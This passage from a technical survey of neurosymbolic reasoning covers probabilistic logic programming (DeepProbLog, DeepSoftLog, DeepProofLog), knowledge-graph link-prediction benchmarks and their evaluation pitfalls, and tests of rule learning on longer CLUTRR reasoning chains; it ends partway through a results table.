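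Training needs gradients, though approximate ones might be good enough. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that the gradient for a fact is the difference between two weighted model counts, one with the fact set to true and one with it set to false. For burglary, these are 0.8 and 0.4, so the gradient is 0.4. Exact gradients are therefore as hard to compute as exact probabilities. For formulas in general, it is also NP-hard to approximate a gradient with a guarantee that the relative error is probably small. Nobody knows of a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and such a method would give a fast way to solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

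One could instead draw worlds at random and count how often the query holds, but the number of samples needed grows as the query's probability shrinks. Suppose a training example has two four-digit numbers that add up to 3916, and an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 1/10. Only 3,917 of the 100 million possible readings of the eight images have that sum, so about one random world in 25,000 is right. With 15-digit numbers, the chance is at most one in 10¹⁵.

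Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident, because most samples then come from the right world or close to it. When Maene and colleagues trained a model on four-digit addition, the sampled gradients suddenly became accurate after about 700 iterations, but the model had been trained with exact gradients up to that point. They also proved that, in the worst case, sampling works only if the network is wrong about no more than a fixed number of facts, however many facts there are. On a large problem, the network may never become that accurate.

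The WeightME method samples only from worlds in which the formula is true, so the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the formula. Drawing the samples requires a program that finds solutions to logical formulas. That task is NP-hard, though such programs are often quick in practice.

Maene and colleagues compared these methods on formulas from an annual model-counting competition, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when an estimated gradient points in the same direction as the true one. WeightME averaged between 0.72 and 0.82 across the three years tested. A fast method that treats the parts of a formula as independent averaged between 0.54 and 0.64, and ordinary sampling with 10,000 worlds never exceeded 0.04. In a separate test on 33 easier formulas, none of the fast approximations could consistently raise the formula's probability by gradient descent, although exact solvers handle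 these formulas easily. The tests included only formulas that an exact solver could handle, because the comparison required the true gradients.

The result about approximation has an exception for formulas that list alternatives, each of which requires several facts. A fast approximation with guarantees has existed for these formulas since 1989. A list of proofs has this form, and *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes DeepProbLog as producing such a list for each query. So once a prover has all the proofs, it can approximate their combined probability with fairly little computation. But the list may be far too long, because the number of proofs grows quickly with depth.

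### DeepSoftLog

DeepProbLog, like Prolog, matches only identical symbols. *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) adds soft unification to ProbLog, so that similar symbols can also match. The resulting system, DeepSoftLog, represents each such match as an extra fact with its own probability. If "landslide" and "earthquake" have similarity 0.5, a proof that matches them uses a fact with probability 0.5.

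They had several objections to the way an NTP does this. One is that its scores can depend on how somebody happens to write a program. Suppose that white and grey have similarity 0.5, grey and black 0.5, and white and black 0.25. There are two ways to tell the prover that each colour is equal to itself:

- write the rule `equal(X, X) :- colour(X)` and list white, grey and black as colours
- write three facts, `equal(White, White)`, `equal(Grey, Grey)` and `equal(Black, Black)`

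The rule and the three facts are logically equivalent, but an NTP gives `equal(White, Black)` a score of 0.25 with the rule and 0.5 with the facts. The score is higher with the facts because the NTP can match the query with `equal(Grey, Grey)`, where the weakest match is 0.5.

The NTP scores this detour through grey higher than the direct match between white and black because it takes the minimum of the similarities. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, no better than the direct match. If similarity is exp(−distance), a detour never scores higher than a direct match, because multiplying similarities adds the distances, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Probabilities also help with training, because every proof can receive a gradient instead of only the best one.

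On Countries, DeepSoftLog used the same rule templates, embedding size and training objective as the original NTP. It scored 97.7 on S2 and 97.9 on S3, compared with 87.4 and 56.7 for the NTP and 91.8 and 94.8 for the conditional prover. When Maene and De Raedt put minimums and maximums back into DeepSoftLog, its score on S2 fell to 23.7. The NTP also uses minimums and maximums but scored much higher, so something else must have contributed to the drop. Perhaps the other settings suited only the probabilistic version.

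To compute an answer's probability exactly, DeepSoftLog has to do weighted model counting. It limits the number of proofs by using soft unification only for symbols that the programmer marks. When exact counting is still too slow, it can keep only the best proofs, but Maene and De Raedt acknowledge that this can bring back the NTP's problem of training the wrong proof.

### Cheaper calculations

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) makes circuits faster to evaluate while keeping the answer exact. The usual software works through a circuit one node at a time, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle. KLay sorts the nodes into layers so that the processor can compute a whole layer at once. On a circuit with about 1.1 million nodes, used to find a path across a map, one training step took 1.6 milliseconds instead of more than 11 seconds.

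KLay doesn't speed up compilation or prevent the circuit from growing. Its circuits for adding one-, two- and three-digit numbers had 776, 12,660 and 1,015,867 nodes, respectively.

Scallop, first described in 2021, keeps only the *k* most probable proofs. With *k* = 1, the probability that Mary calls would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. Leaving out proofs can only lower the result, and the error is small if a few proofs account for most of the probability. Keeping fewer proofs does not always save time. In the KLay experiments, Scallop with *k* = 3 took 52 seconds per pass through the training data for one-digit addition, compared with 242 for DeepProbLog, but for two-digit addition Scallop took 601 seconds and DeepProbLog took 323.

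A-NeSI, from 2023, trains a neural network to predict the result of the probability calculation. The prediction is fast but can be wrong, and there is no calculation from proofs to inspect.

*DeepStochLog* (2021) assigns probabilities to the steps a prover takes, rather than to facts as DeepProbLog does. At each step the prover picks one of the available rules at random, with probabilities that add up to 1. To prove that the alarm went off, it might pick the burglary rule with probability 0.7 and the earthquake rule with probability 0.3. It can't pick both in the same attempt, so the two derivations (sequences of proof steps) are mutually exclusive, and adding their probabilities gives the correct total without weighted model counting.

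The result is the probability that the prover reaches a proof, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. Suppose we know for certain that there was a burglary, that there was no earthquake, and that Mary hears the alarm. Mary is then certain to call, but this prover succeeds only 70% of the time. Training can correct that figure, but it still measures the prover's choices. DeepStochLog also has to add up all the derivations, which can be very numerous.

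### Proof search as a decision process

*DeepProofLog* (AAAI 2026) also assigns probabilities to derivations, but a neural network chooses each step based on all the goals that remain to be proved. The system treats the search for a proof as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. The state is the list of goals still to prove. Each action applies a rule or fact to the first goal, and the process ends when the list is empty or no action is possible.

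One way to prove the query `locatedIn(Italy, Europe)` is to apply the rule that a country lies where its neighbour lies. The rule replaces the query with two goals, `neighborOf(Italy, Z)` and `locatedIn(Z, Europe)`. If the knowledge base contains the facts that Italy borders France and that France is in Europe, two more moves finish the proof. The reward is 1 for proving a true statement, −1 for proving a false one, and 0 for everything else.

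The same rule proves that Turkey is in Europe, because Turkey borders Greece. If the training data label this statement false, the prover loses a point. The system therefore has an extra move for giving up, which the network can learn to use when a proof looks misleading. To choose a move, the network computes a vector for the current list of goals and for each possible next list, compares them, and turns the results into probabilities. The expected reward for a true statement equals the probability of proving it, so maximizing the reward makes proofs of true statements more likely and proofs of false ones less likely.

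The training method depends on how many different positions can occur. If there are few, the system can use dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each position once and reuses it, giving exact results. If there are too many, it uses reinforcement learning, which tries out derivations and adjusts the network according to the rewards.

The researchers tested both versions on adding two numbers with *N* handwritten digits each, with a 24-hour limit on training. The table gives the percentage of sums that each system got completely right. EXAL is another approximate system that uses sampling.

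| System | *N* = 4 | *N* = 15 | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLay | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| DeepStochLog | 92.7 | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop | 92.3 | Timed out | Timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 93.5 | 77.1 | Timed out |
| A-NeSI | 92.6 | 75.9 | Timed out |
| EXAL | 91.8 | 73.3 | Timed out |
| DeepProofLog, exact | 94.0 | 80.8 | 37.8 |
| DeepProofLog, reinforcement learning | 93.5 | 76.9 | 0.0 |

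The system has to read 200 digits correctly to get a sum right, so an accuracy of 37.8% means it reads each digit correctly about 99.5% of the time. Training took under two hours. With 500 digits per number, the exact version still got 6% of the sums right.

Much of this success comes from the program the researchers wrote, which adds one column at a time and carries a 1 when necessary. The number of positions therefore grows only in proportion to *N*, while programs that represent every possible sum separately grow exponentially. DeepSoftLog also adds by columns, and Maene and De Raedt reported 25.6% for it at 100 digits. It timed out in the later comparison because it was slow, and 15 digits had already taken about 22 of the 24 hours allowed.

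The task tests how long a proof can get, not how well a system reasons over a knowledge base. The rules of addition are given and every proof has the same form, so the system doesn't have to search thousands of facts for the few that matter. A large knowledge base would also probably have too many positions for the exact version. For such knowledge bases, the researchers used reinforcement learning, the version that scored 0% at 100 digits. It finished training within five hours but settled on a poor strategy, which they attribute to the huge number of possible combinations.

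The learned search does save work on knowledge bases. For the test questions in Family, a dataset of about 20,000 facts about relatives, DeepProofLog evaluated 12,334 ground formulas. The limited grounding methods of Ontiveros and colleagues produced 18,071 at depth 1, 45,466 at depth 2 and 181,095 at depth 3. These counts exclude the derivations DeepProofLog tries during training.

The gain in accuracy is less clear. On WN18RR, DeepProofLog reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.834, compared with 0.833 for the embedding model RotatE, which uses no rules. DeepProofLog starts from RotatE's scores and learns an adjustment to them, so the proofs added almost nothing here. SBR, one of the systems that rely on grounding, also started from RotatE and reached 0.840. On Family, DeepProofLog improved more on RotatE, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.968.

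*DeepProofLog* reports in its appendix that each knowledge-base experiment used only one random seed, so a difference of 0.001 means little. It also ranks each correct answer against 200 randomly chosen wrong ones, although WN18RR has about 40,000 constants. This makes the task easier, so the figures are not comparable with results that rank all the candidates.

DeepProofLog's proofs are readable. One of them shows that person 2266 is the uncle of person 2252 because 2266 is the uncle of 2252's brother, which follows from 2266 being the uncle of that brother's sister. But part of the final score comes from RotatE, so the proof can't fully explain why one answer ranks above another.

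### Faster hardware

Graphics processors are built to multiply large, regular grids of numbers, but logical and probabilistic calculations rarely take that form. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured six neuro-symbolic systems in *REASON* and found that these calculations took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, a system that proves geometry theorems, they took 64% of the time but made up only 19% of the arithmetic. The processor spent much of the extra time waiting for data scattered across memory.

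Wan and colleagues designed a chip to work alongside a graphics processor. The chip's arithmetic units form a tree, which suits circuits of additions and multiplications. Its software first removes the parts of a circuit that contribute little to the result. They report that the chip runs 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and small embedded graphics processors, completing a task in 0.8 seconds and using about 2 watts.

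A speed-up could make a medium-sized problem fast enough for a robot, but it doesn't change how quickly the problem grows. In the KLay experiments, going from two-digit to three-digit addition made the circuit 80 times as large, so even a fiftyfold speed-up would not offset the added digit.

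## How do these systems perform on large knowledge bases?

"Large" means something modest in this research. Minervini and colleagues cite counts of 637 million facts for Freebase and more than 18 billion for Google's Knowledge Graph, while most experiments use extracts like these:

| Benchmark | Source | Constants | Predicates | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | WordNet | 40,943 | 18 | 151,442 |
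| WN18RR | WordNet | 40,943 | 11 | 93,003 |
| FB15k-237 | Freebase | 14,541 | 237 | 310,116 |
| ogbl-wikikg2 | Wikidata | 2.5 million | 535 | 16 million |

FB15k-237 has roughly one fact for every 2,000 in Freebase, and even ogbl-wikikg2 has only one for every 40.

### Why WN18RR replaced WN18

WordNet has one predicate for "is part of" and another for "has as a part", and WN18 contains both versions of many facts. The random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. A model can then answer a test question by finding the training fact that links the same two constants and reversing it. Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 in 2015 to address the same flaw in an older Freebase extract. In 2018, Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR, which keeps only one predicate from each inverse pair in WN18. Reversing a fact still answers some WN18RR questions, because the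 dataset includes symmetric predicates, such as the one that links words derived from each other.

The greedy NTP, which prunes its search to a few facts and rules per goal, had an MRR of 0.942 on WN18, equal to ComplEx and slightly above Neural LP (0.940). It ranked the correct answer in the top three for 94.31% of questions and in the top ten for only slightly more, 94.51%. One would expect this if the prover usually either found a reversed fact and ranked its answer first, or found no useful evidence.

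Most of the WN18 proofs that Minervini and colleagues show are of this kind. The prover infers that Congo is part of Africa because Africa has Congo as a part, with a score of 0.995, and that Texas has Odessa as a part because Odessa is part of Texas. A second proof about Congo starts from the fact that Congo is an instance of "African country" and relies on the similarity between the embeddings of "African country" and "Africa". It also has only one step, and it scores 0.787.

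On WN18RR, all three systems fell to less than half of their WN18 scores. The greedy NTP scored 0.434, behind ComplEx at 0.440 and Neural LP at 0.463. It had matched the best systems on WN18 mainly because WN18 was easy.

### Ties can inflate a score

Neural LP has several published scores on WN18RR, including 0.463. Sadeghian and colleagues reported 0.435 for Neural LP and 0.486 for their own system, DRUM. For *RNNLogic*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2020) reran both systems and got 0.381 for Neural LP and 0.382 for DRUM.

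Part of the explanation may be how an evaluation treats ties. Suppose a model gives the correct answer and nine wrong ones the same top score. Many evaluations rank an answer by counting only the candidates with strictly higher scores, so the correct answer ranks first and gets a reciprocal rank of 1. Qu and colleagues instead average the reciprocal rank over all possible orderings of the tied candidates, which gives (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29. Rule learners are prone to ties because candidates supported by the same rules can get identical scores, and every candidate that no rule reaches scores zero. An NTP also gives candidates the same score if their best proofs share a weakest match.

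On FB15k-237, DRUM dropped from 0.343 to 0.238 in the rerun, while Neural LP barely changed, from 0.240 to 0.237. DRUM's apparent lead over Neural LP disappeared on both benchmarks. The theorem about false combinations of rules still holds, but avoiding such combinations did little to improve accuracy on these benchmarks.

### RNNLogic and NBFNet

RNNLogic uses a recurrent network, the generator, to write candidate rules for a predicate, one condition at a time. A second part, the predictor, learns a weight for each rule and scores an answer by adding the rule's weight once for every path by which the rule reaches that answer. RNNLogic then picks out the rules that favour the correct answer over the other candidates and trains the generator to produce more like them. The predictor therefore weighs only a limited set of rules, whereas Neural LP and DRUM spread weight over every possible chain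 at once. The RNNLogic+ variant replaces the sum with a neural network that combines about 100 rules per predicate on FB15k-237 and 200 on WN18RR. Both versions can also use embeddings from RotatE. The basic version without embeddings is the easiest to inspect, since every score is a sum over rules that a person can read.

*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced NBFNet, which uses paths but no explicit rules. It is a graph neural network, a model that passes vectors along the links of a graph. To find Bart's grandfather, NBFNet gives Bart a vector representing the question and everyone else a vector of zeros. Each layer then computes a new vector for every constant by multiplying each neighbour's vector by a vector for the connecting predicate and combining the results. After six layers, Abe's vector summarizes all the paths of up to six hops between him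 and Bart, and a small network turns it into a score. NBFNet never lists the paths individually, which would take exponentially more time as their length grew. Neural LP and DRUM are special cases that use a single number for each constant instead of a vector, and combine the numbers by ordinary addition and multiplication.

NBFNet produces no rules, but Zhu and colleagues extract paths from it afterwards by calculating how much a small change to each link would alter the prediction. For Oliver Hardy's nationality, the highest-weighted path runs through an American who impersonated him.

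The next table gives MRR on the two harder benchmarks. Neural LP, DRUM and RNNLogic appear with the stricter treatment of ties.

| System | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 0.237 | 0.381 | Weighted rules |
| DRUM | 0.238 | 0.382 | Weighted rules |
| Greedy NTP | not reported | 0.434 | Rules and proofs |
| RNNLogic, rules only | 0.288 | 0.455 | Weighted rules and paths |
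| RNNLogic+, rules only | 0.299 | 0.489 | Rules, combined by a network |
| RNNLogic+ with RotatE | 0.349 | 0.513 | Rules, for part of the score |
| ComplEx, early version | 0.247 | 0.44 | Nothing |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.476 | Nothing |
| ComplEx, improved training | 0.388 | 0.488 | Nothing |
| NBFNet | 0.415 | 0.551 | Paths, extracted afterwards |
| A\*Net | 0.411 | 0.549 | Paths, extracted afterwards |

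NBFNet leads on both benchmarks, with A\*Net, a faster relative, just behind. (DeepProofLog's 0.834 on WN18RR is not included in the table because it comes from an easier test.) Rules do relatively well on WN18RR, where RNNLogic+ without embeddings slightly beats even the improved ComplEx. On FB15k-237, which has far more predicates, the best result from rules alone is 0.299, well below RotatE. A baseline's score can also depend heavily on its training. The improved ComplEx, which also learns to predict which predicate links two constants, beats the early version by 0.14 on FB15k-237.

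Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Neurosymbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs*, try to extract readable rules from a network that passes messages in a similar way. Their system, Tunsr, starts from the constant in the question and expands outwards along stored facts. At each step it keeps two sets of attention weights, one that depends on the particular constants and one that depends only on the predicates. It then builds rules one condition at a time, using the predicate-only weights as measures of confidence.

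### Are rules the problem, or the search for them?

The weak scores of differentiable rule learners could mean that rules are too crude to predict facts well, or that these systems are bad at finding and weighting good ones. Qu and colleagues supply some evidence for the second explanation. They trained several systems on 30% of the facts in Kinship and UMLS:

| System | Kinship MRR | UMLS MRR |
|---|---|---|
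| Conditional theorem prover | 0.335 | 0.404 |
| Neural LP | 0.302 | 0.483 |
| DRUM | 0.334 | 0.548 |
| Markov logic networks | 0.351 | 0.688 |
| RNNLogic, rules only | 0.639 | 0.745 |
| RotatE | 0.651 | 0.744 |

RNNLogic and the conditional prover can both use chain rules, but RNNLogic scores nearly twice as high on each dataset, about the same as RotatE. Markov logic networks, an older method that attaches weights to logical rules, also beat the prover on UMLS by a wide margin. The prover may have done poorly because it had so little data, since it had scored around 0.85 on UMLS with 80% of the facts. A rival team may also have tuned it less carefully than its designers would have. But RNNLogic also did much worse when Qu and colleagues trained its generator with ordinary reinforcement learning, scoring 0.312 on Kinship and 0.504 on UMLS. The rules had the same form in both cases, so the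 difference came from how the system learned which ones to generate.

Symbolic miners offer another comparison. RuleN, a forerunner of AnyBURL, also finds rules by sampling paths. Zhu and colleagues compare published results for it with NBFNet on eight datasets in which the test graph contains none of the constants from training. ComplEx and RotatE cannot do this task at all, because they have no vectors for the new constants, whereas a rule about grandfathers applies to any family. Each question had 50 randomly chosen wrong answers, and these are the average shares of questions with the correct answer in the top ten:

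| System | Four FB15k-237 splits | Four WN18RR splits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 55% | 64% |
| DRUM | 55% | 64% |
| RuleN | 75% | 71% |
| NBFNet | 92% | 91% |

RuleN beat both differentiable rule learners on seven of the eight datasets, so learning rules by gradient descent evidently gave no advantage here over sampling and counting. NBFNet, which doesn't use rules, did better still, so using rules also lowers performance somewhat.

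That trade-off also appears on FB15k-237, where NBFNet scored 0.388 even when it combined its messages by plain addition, compared with 0.238 for DRUM. A vector can record more about how two constants are connected than a single number can, but it is harder to interpret.

Differentiable systems can be fast if they score all the candidate answers in one pass. With 40 processor cores and four graphics processors, Neural LP and DRUM needed 2.1 minutes for the FB15k-237 test questions, and NBFNet needed 4 minutes. GraIL, a graph network that extracts a separate piece of the graph for each candidate, would have needed about a month.

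Memory remains a problem because NBFNet sends messages along every link in the graph at every layer. On ogbl-wikikg2 it ran out of memory even with one question at a time. *A\*Net* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by learning to assign a priority to each constant it has reached and, at each step, passing messages only from the highest-priority ones. On the same graph, it used 0.2% of the constants and 0.2% of the links per step and scored 0.677, compared with 0.639 for the best embedding model. It also had 6.8 million parameters to the embedding model's 250 million, because it learns vectors for predicates but not for individual constants.

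On FB15k-237, A\*Net sent 14 times fewer messages than NBFNet, but training was only about twice as fast, because graphics processors handle small irregular pieces of a graph less efficiently. The learned priorities also helped less there than one might expect, giving an MRR of 0.411, compared with 0.378 for choosing constants at random and 0.347 for favouring constants with many links. Presumably, many FB15k-237 answers have so many supporting paths that a random selection still catches some.

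Soft unification was the main obstacle to scaling the original NTP, because it makes every fact a possible next step. NBFNet, A\*Net and symbolic miners such as AMIE instead move from one constant to another only where the knowledge base links them.

### One model for many knowledge graphs

All the systems described so far need training on each new set of predicates. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ULTRA, a model that can answer questions about a graph whose constants and predicates are both new to it.

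ULTRA first builds a second graph whose nodes are the predicates. In the Simpson example, Homer comes second in a fatherOf fact and first in a parentOf fact, so ULTRA links fatherOf to parentOf. The links come in four kinds, depending on whether the shared constant comes first or second in each fact. The same kinds exist in any knowledge graph, so ULTRA can apply what it learns about them to other graphs. A graph neural network uses this second graph to compute a vector for each predicate, and a version of NBFNet uses those vectors to score the answers.

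Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and an extract from Wikidata. They then tested it without further training on 40 other graphs for which comparable results existed, and its average MRR was 0.395. The best published models, each trained on the graph in question, averaged 0.344. ULTRA's advantage came from the smaller graphs with new constants. On 13 graphs with a fixed set of constants, many of them larger, ULTRA averaged 0.312 and the specialized models averaged 0.348. Some extra training on each graph raised ULTRA's average to 0.379. On the three graphs it had trained on, ULTRA averaged 0.407, while specialized models averaged 0.439. None of the test graphs had more than about 120,000 constants, so these tests don't show that ULTRA can handle a graph the size of ogbl-wikikg2.

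More data did not help much either, as accuracy levelled off once the training mix contained more than three graphs. Early attempts to enlarge the model beyond its 177,000 parameters brought no significant gain. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) presents a successor, MOTIF, that can use patterns among more than two predicates at a time. Of 23 graphs with new constants and predicates, MOTIF had a higher MRR than ULTRA on nine, a lower one on twelve and the same on two. Its largest gain was on Metafam, where it scored 0.344 to ULTRA's 0.238.

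### How many hops do multi-hop questions need?

Link prediction means predicting one missing fact at a time. Complex query answering, a related line of research, deals with questions that chain or combine several facts, such as "Which actor performed in a film that was shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray?" Some of the facts are missing, so a model has to predict them. Benchmarks made from FB15k-237 and NELL995, a knowledge graph that a program extracted from web pages, label these questions by the number of links.

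Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, counted how many of those links a model really has to predict. Kirsten Dunst is a correct answer to the film question because of *Spider-Man 2*, and only one of the three links behind that answer is missing from the training data. A database lookup supplies the other two. Andy Serkis, who was in *King Kong*, is an answer for which all three are missing. Answers like Dunst make up almost the whole benchmark:

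| Type of question | Dataset | One link missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop chain | FB15k-237 | 98.1% | 1.9% | – |
| Two-hop chain | NELL995 | 97.6% | 2.4% | – |
| Three-hop chain | FB15k-237 | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-hop chain | NELL995 | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

This follows from the way the benchmarks hide facts. Suppose 10% of facts are missing at random. A two-hop chain then lacks exactly one link 18% of the time and both links 1% of the time, so 18 of every 19 incomplete chains need a single prediction. Real gaps can be much larger. According to Niu and colleagues, 75% of people in Freebase have no recorded nationality. If 75% of all links were missing, three of every five incomplete chains would need two predictions.

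The average scores are therefore a poor measure of performance on harder questions. On three-hop chains from FB15k-237, the best system, QTO, had an MRR of 0.156 overall, 0.158 when one link was missing and 0.050 when all three were. Gregucci and colleagues also modified an older system, CQD, so that stored facts always got the maximum score. Its MRR on the same questions rose from 0.078 to 0.110, about level with several more elaborate systems. Much of the apparent progress in multi-hop reasoning could thus come from predicting one link well and memorizing the rest.

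New benchmarks contain equal numbers of questions at each level of difficulty, and their creators advise against using the old ones. QTO's score on questions that combine three conditions fell from 0.546 on the old benchmarks to 0.101 on the new ones. *CQD-SHAP* (2025), which explains the answers of such systems, has since adopted the new benchmarks. An equal mix is still arbitrary, so separate scores for each level are more informative than any average.

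Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Still Counts*, compared five neural systems with a training-free method on these benchmarks. To answer where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located when the facts about both his team and its location are missing, the method replaces Judge with "anyone", counts the paths from any player through any team to each place, and ranks the places by that count. It breaks ties with looser counts. For three-hop chains on the new version of FB15k-237, its MRR was 0.039, and only one neural system did better, with 0.040.

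The counting method gives the same ranking whichever player the question names, so matching it is a poor result for a system meant to reason about a specific player, such as Aaron Judge. But the neural systems did much better than the counting method on one-hop questions and on most questions that combine conditions. Their top answers also overlapped little with those of the counting method, and combining the two improved the results, so the neural systems were probably not just counting paths.

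Random splits may also inflate scores on ordinary link prediction. For a third benchmark, built from political event records, Gregucci and colleagues trained the systems on the earliest 80% of the facts and tested them on later ones. The best MRR for one-hop questions was 0.166, compared with 0.467 on FB15k-237. The datasets differ in other ways, but systems that have to predict new facts, rather than fill in missing old ones, are unlikely to match the scores in the tables above.

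The finding about complex questions doesn't directly undermine those tables, since their test questions were never said to involve more than one missing fact. The relevant measure for link prediction is how many known facts a system has to chain together to support the missing one. NBFNet's results give an indication, because each layer extends the paths it can use by one hop. On FB15k-237 its MRR was 0.345 with two layers, 0.409 with four, 0.415 with six and 0.416 with eight. Paths of three or four hops seem to help considerably and longer ones hardly at all, although extra layers also add parameters, which could account for some of the gain.

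## Do learned rules still work on longer chains of reasoning?

A correct rule works on chains of any length because it can be applied repeatedly. For example, the rule that a grandson's brother is also a grandson still holds when the chain adds a second brother or a tenth. A model that has learned the right rules from short chains should therefore solve much longer ones. A network that has only learned to recognize familiar chains lacks this advantage, because the exact chain in a ten-step question was probably not in its training data.

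Link prediction benchmarks hardly test whether learned rules work on longer chains, since few of their questions seem to need more than three or four hops. The original NTP would have failed such a test because it never uses the same rule twice in one proof. Conditional theorem provers generate rules for each goal and can reuse a rule as often as the depth limit allows.

### How CLUTRR works

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, a set of family puzzles. Here is a four-step puzzle, shortened from an example in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). Kenneth's wife is Stella, Stella's son is Gregory, Gregory's son is Jim, and Jim's brother is Adrian. How is Adrian related to Kenneth?

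1. A wife's son is a son, so Gregory is Kenneth's son.
2. A son's son is a grandson, so Jim is Kenneth's grandson.
3. A grandson's brother is a grandson, so Adrian is Kenneth's grandson.

The full example has a fifth fact, that Adrian has a brother called Juan. Applying the third rule again shows that Juan is a grandson too. Puzzles with only two facts are enough to teach all three rules.

Sinha and colleagues' program makes each puzzle by generating a random family and picking two members. It then works backwards from their relationship to a chain of facts that implies it. Crowdworkers wrote 6,016 short passages, each covering one to three facts, and the program joins these into longer stories. It assigns names at random so that they contain no clues to the answer. Crowdworkers with a time limit solved more than 70% of puzzles with up to three steps but only 40–50% of longer ones. Trained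 annotators with unlimited time solved them all.

A system can receive a puzzle as a story or as a graph with labelled links. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) found that, on stories, frontier reasoning models beat every other system it compared that lacked hand-written rules. The conditional prover's 2020 experiment used graphs and compared it with much smaller networks.

### The conditional prover's results

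Minervini and colleagues used two training sets, one of puzzles with two or three steps and one of puzzles with two to four. They tested on puzzles of up to ten steps and ran every system with ten random seeds. Some of the competing networks work directly on graphs, while the others read the facts as a sequence.

The original paper only plots the accuracies, but *R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives them as numbers. The table lists the percentages for the first length beyond the training puzzles and for ten steps. The three provers differ in how they generate rules.

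| System | Training on 2–3: 4 steps | 10 steps | Training on 2–4: 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional prover, linear | 98 | 89 | 99 | 95 |
| Conditional prover, attention | 99 | 90 | 99 | 91 |
| Conditional prover, memory | 97 | 89 | 98 | 90 |
| Greedy NTP | 49 | 31 | 68 | 52 |
| LSTM | 98 | 75 | 98 | 78 |
| GRU | 89 | 60 | 95 | 75 |
| Simple recurrent network | 86 | 48 | 93 | 64 |
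| Convolutional network | 95 | 70 | 100 | 92 |
| Convolutional network with highway layers | 90 | 50 | 99 | 84 |
| Multi-head attention | 81 | 67 | 88 | 70 |
| Graph attention network | 91 | 45 | 99 | 68 |
| Graph convolutional network | 84 | 39 | 94 | 41 |

After training on puzzles of two and three steps, the conditional provers lost 8 or 9 points of accuracy between four-step and ten-step puzzles, while the graph networks lost about half their accuracy. The greedy NTP also uses rules but did worse than any other system on four-step puzzles, so being able to reuse rules helps a prover only if training finds good ones.

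Results from the LSTM, a general-purpose network from 1997 that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes, complicate the comparison. The figures in the table come from networks whose settings the team had tuned on three-step puzzles. With settings tuned on nine-step puzzles, the LSTM reached 84% at ten steps after training on two and three steps, and 92% after training on two to four. The 92% is higher than the scores of two of the three conditional provers. Tuning on nine-step puzzles leaks some information about long chains, so the table is the stricter test. In the table, the linear prover leads the LSTM by 14 and 17 points at ten steps.

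An LSTM that receives the facts in order could keep a running answer (wife, son, grandson, grandson), which amounts to applying the rules from left to right. This can't fully explain the LSTM's result, because the GRU has a similar design and did much worse.

The provers' scores also depend on the training run. Morris and colleagues trained attention-based provers with eight rule modules from 30 random starts. The provers averaged 78% on ten-step puzzles, and the best run reached 87%, compared with the 91% that Minervini and colleagues reported. The average was only 2 points higher on four-step puzzles, so the errors probably came from rules the provers had failed to learn rather than from the length of the chains.

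### A graph instead of a story

The main caveat is that the provers received a graph that already identified every person and relation, rather than the text of a story. Minervini and colleagues describe handling free text as an open problem.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models had more trouble reading the stories than reasoning about them. On stories with two or three steps, the best text model scored 67%, while a graph attention network given the facts scored 100%. The text models caught up when the training and test stories used the same crowdworkers' passages, so their lower scores were mostly due to new wording.

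The graphs were also unusually clean, because they contained only the facts on the chain. When Sinha and colleagues added facts that formed a second, unnecessary route between people on the chain, the graph network's accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, though it recovered to 98% after training on puzzles with such additions. The conditional provers were not tested this way.

### Systems built for long chains

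Lu and colleagues' system, R5, takes the path between two people and repeatedly replaces two neighbouring relations with one until a single relation is left. It learns which pair to merge through reinforcement learning and stores the rules for merging in a table that a person can read. If it has no rule for a pair, it can insert an invented relation as a placeholder and determine its meaning later.

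The order in which a model merges relations matters. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) illustrates this with the chain father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother. A model working from the left soon has to represent a grandfather's niece, a relation that may never have occurred in training. If it merges the last five relations first, it finds the father's aunt, who is a great-aunt.

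Khalid and Schockaert's own system, EpiGNN, is a graph neural network without explicit rules. It gives each person a set of probabilities over a few abstract relations to the first person in the question. It learns one table of how any two of these relations combine and uses that table at every link. It works from both ends of the chain, which reduces the problem with merging order.

*Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) instead used a vector for every pair of people. To update the vector for Kenneth and Jim, the network combines the vector for Kenneth and Gregory with the vector for Gregory and Jim, and does the same for every other possible person in the middle.

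The next table gives accuracy after training on chains of two to four steps. NCRL, from *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), also learns to shorten a path by merging relations.

| System | 5 steps | 10 steps | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| NCRL | 100% | 97% | Yes |
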